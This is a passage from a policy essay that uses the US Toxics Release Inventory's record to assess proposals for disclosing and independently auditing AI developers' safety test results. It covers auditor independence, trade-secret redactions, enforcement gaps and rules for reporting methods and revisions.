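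Finally, timing matters more. Many chemicals in the inventory do harm through years of exposure, so a correction that comes two years late still helps people who will breathe next year's air. A single AI-assisted attack could kill many people before anyone corrected anything. Suppose an error hides a 1% chance of disaster each month. If someone finds the error after a month, the public has run a 1% risk. If it takes a year, the risk is:

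1 − 0.99¹² = 11%

The inventory mainly covers routine releases. The worst AI harms are more like accidents, which it was never designed to address, so the rest of the 1986 Act may be a better model for them. Other AI harms build up slowly. The forever chemicals essay gives the example of a hiring system that keeps ranking certain candidates lower, and yearly public figures might work well for a problem like that.

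### Disclosure, audits and government examiners

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for the report by Bommasani and colleagues in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on AI safety. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers publish information and outsiders check it. They generally prefer publication to confidential reporting, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. But they don't think publication is enough, and they also want legal protection for whistleblowers and independent testers.

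The inventory's record supports the emphasis on outsiders, since journalists and advocacy groups did much of the useful checking. It also suggests that a government that starts with disclosure and plans to add verification later may never add it. Form R still lacks the quantities outsiders would need to check a figure, forty years after Congress ordered a study of them.

An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), suggested that developers confidentially share their safety-test results and near misses with governments, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed information would receive any from their competitors. This gives companies a reason to take part that the inventory never offered, but less reason to be accurate, because a developer could contribute a vague or flattering report and still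 read everyone else's. Outside experts could catch some of these problems, but the public would see little of the reporting.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors deep access to companies' private information. They also propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, because a new version of a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Expiring findings would be a clear improvement on the inventory, where an old estimate can stay in the database indefinitely.

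They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The experiment in Gujarat suggests this should be settled first, because strict rules did little good there while the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

ARI's blueprint goes further and would have the government do all the examining at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market for private examiners exists. If one emerges, each developer would pick an accredited examiner for each type of risk, and the government would examine the developer as well. In a final stage, the government would assign a second private examiner to replace most of its own examinations, though it would always do some itself. Fees would pass through a regulator-run fund, and a large difference between two examinations would prompt a review.

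Of the proposals, this one is closest to Gujarat's reform. The developer would still choose one of its two examiners, but that examiner would know that someone else was checking the same thing. The main doubt is whether the government could carry out its share of the examination. Shen and colleagues write that government agencies have few if any AI experts. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a team of them, though the institute ran out of time to finish testing Astra.

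### Doubts about enforcement and effect

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in laws on training data that could also affect laws on test results. The required information may not serve the law's purpose, nobody may check that it is true, and nobody may change their behavior because of it. California's training data law, AB 2013, illustrates the second gap. It names no enforcement agency, and violations carry penalties of at most $2,500. The EU, by contrast, can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking some of its transparency rules.

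Honest disclosure can also leave a developer worse off than saying nothing. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books risks a lawsuit from their authors, so it may prefer the small penalty for not disclosing. Something similar could happen with danger tests if an honest result delayed a release and the fine for a vague summary was low. This is a prediction about incentives, and Shen and colleagues don't measure how often developers act on them.

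Guha and colleagues conclude from research on other industries that disclosure works best when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. People could understand the inventory fairly well once Scorecard and others had translated the data, but verification was poor. The biggest weakness of AI test results may be that many people can't act on them. A customer can switch to a safer model, but someone who never uses AI can't avoid an attack that a stranger plans with it. Most of the useful pressure would therefore have to come from governments, insurers and large business customers.

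Disclosure might even do harm. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice, while their clients felt awkward about rejecting it. Developers might feel that publishing a risk entitles them to take it. But the studies concerned personal advice, so they are weak evidence about how publishing a system card would affect a company's behavior.

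### Trade secrets and cost

Developers can object that publishing their test methods would help competitors. Under US law, almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and its secrecy has commercial value. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, looked at four state bills as they stood in September 2025. All four let developers redact whatever they thought necessary to protect their trade secrets, and none had a process for challenging those redactions. A developer could therefore hide an entire testing procedure and still comply.

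Hattingh proposed requiring companies to disclose a secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the state attorney general challenge redactions. Some federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work somewhat like this, and they also let members of the public ask for a challenge.

States that grant AI developers broad secrecy now may find it hard to reverse that later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that EPA couldn't freely publish pesticide data it had promised Monsanto to keep secret, because doing so would take the company's property. Data that Monsanto submitted after the promise ended had no such protection. Hattingh warns that AI developers could make a similar argument against a stricter law if today's laws lead them to expect secrecy.

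The inventory offers a sensible compromise between secrecy and disclosure. A factory can ask to keep a chemical's name secret, but it has to justify the request and still report the pounds released. A developer could similarly withhold its test questions, which might help an attacker or end up in another model's training data, but publish the score and how it ran the test. Bommasani and colleagues add that publishing what competitors already know does little harm, and that developers can give the government more sensitive details in confidence.

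They also raise a constitutional problem, since forcing a company to publish something can violate its freedom of speech. US courts are more likely to allow such a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A score on a stated test probably fits that description much better than a verdict that a model is dangerous. So a law that requires measurements may be more likely to survive a court challenge, even though developers have the most discretion in their judgments.

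Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers than for small factories. ARI would cover only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training over the past year. An audit costing $2 million (an invented figure) would add at most 2% to that spending. Delays could matter more than cost. Guha and colleagues point out that required paperwork can slow updates to a model, including updates that fix its faults.

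A cutoff also brings back the inventory's threshold problem. A developer that spent $99 million would fall outside the system, however capable its model was. ARI recognizes that computing power is an imperfect guide to ability, because better methods let developers build more capable models with less of it, and it wants the regulator to review that cutoff regularly.

### Four rules for AI results

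The inventory's record implies that AI developers should describe their methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The method codes on Form R give far less detail than that. An AI developer would need to say which version of the model it tested, how it counted refusals, which safeguards were on, and what tools and computing budget the model had. It should also say whether it put as much effort into its danger tests as into the tests it advertises.

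Although even a perfect description wouldn't improve a bad test, a common format would make the answers easier to compare. California's privacy disclosures had no standard format, and Shen and colleagues quote a description of them as "functionally useless".

Developers should also log their revisions, keeping the old figure with the date and reason for the change. Otherwise readers may notice a change only by accident, as with Vantage's ethylene oxide figures, or be unable to tell whether a figure rose or fell, as with Astra's HealthBench scores. The log should include changes to thresholds and tests as well as scores.

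A company that expects a fine for every correction may leave its mistakes uncorrected. For filings on automated AI research, ARI proposes penalizing knowingly false statements but protecting developers who correct their own errors in good faith. The same principle would make sense for test results, though it wouldn't stop a developer from looking only for errors that make its model seem more dangerous than it is, as some companies may have done with ethylene oxide.

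Random re-tests would help with that, because the developer wouldn't decide where to look. Suppose a system card reports 60 results, six of them wrong, and a checker repeats six at random. The chance of missing every wrong result is:

(54/60) × (53/59) × (52/58) × (51/57) × (50/56) × (49/55) = 52%

The checker would therefore find at least one error about half the time, or about 75% of the time if it repeated 12 results. If only one result was wrong, the chance of finding it would be 10%, or 20% with 12 repeated results. Random checks are good at exposing general carelessness, but they could easily miss a single false result that determines whether a model is judged safe to release. The checker should also always repeat the results closest to a danger threshold, and would need access to the version without safeguards.

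The fourth rule, that developers shouldn't choose their checkers, has the best evidence because the Gujarat experiment was randomized. But assigning the auditors was only one part of that reform and might do much less alone. The bonus for accuracy would be especially hard to copy. An AI examiner could earn one for getting a reproducible score, but rewarding accuracy about the danger itself would require a true value to compare the examiner's findings with.

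The small number of developers is another difficulty. An examiner with five clients that pay equal fees gets 20% of its income from each, and one with two clients gets half from each. ARI wants to cap the share of an examiner's income that can come from one developer, but the cap would therefore have to be fairly loose.

An honest checker also needs someone who will act on the findings, as Gujarat's regulator could by shutting down the worst polluters. ARI would similarly let senior federal officials immediately halt the development or release of an AI model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.
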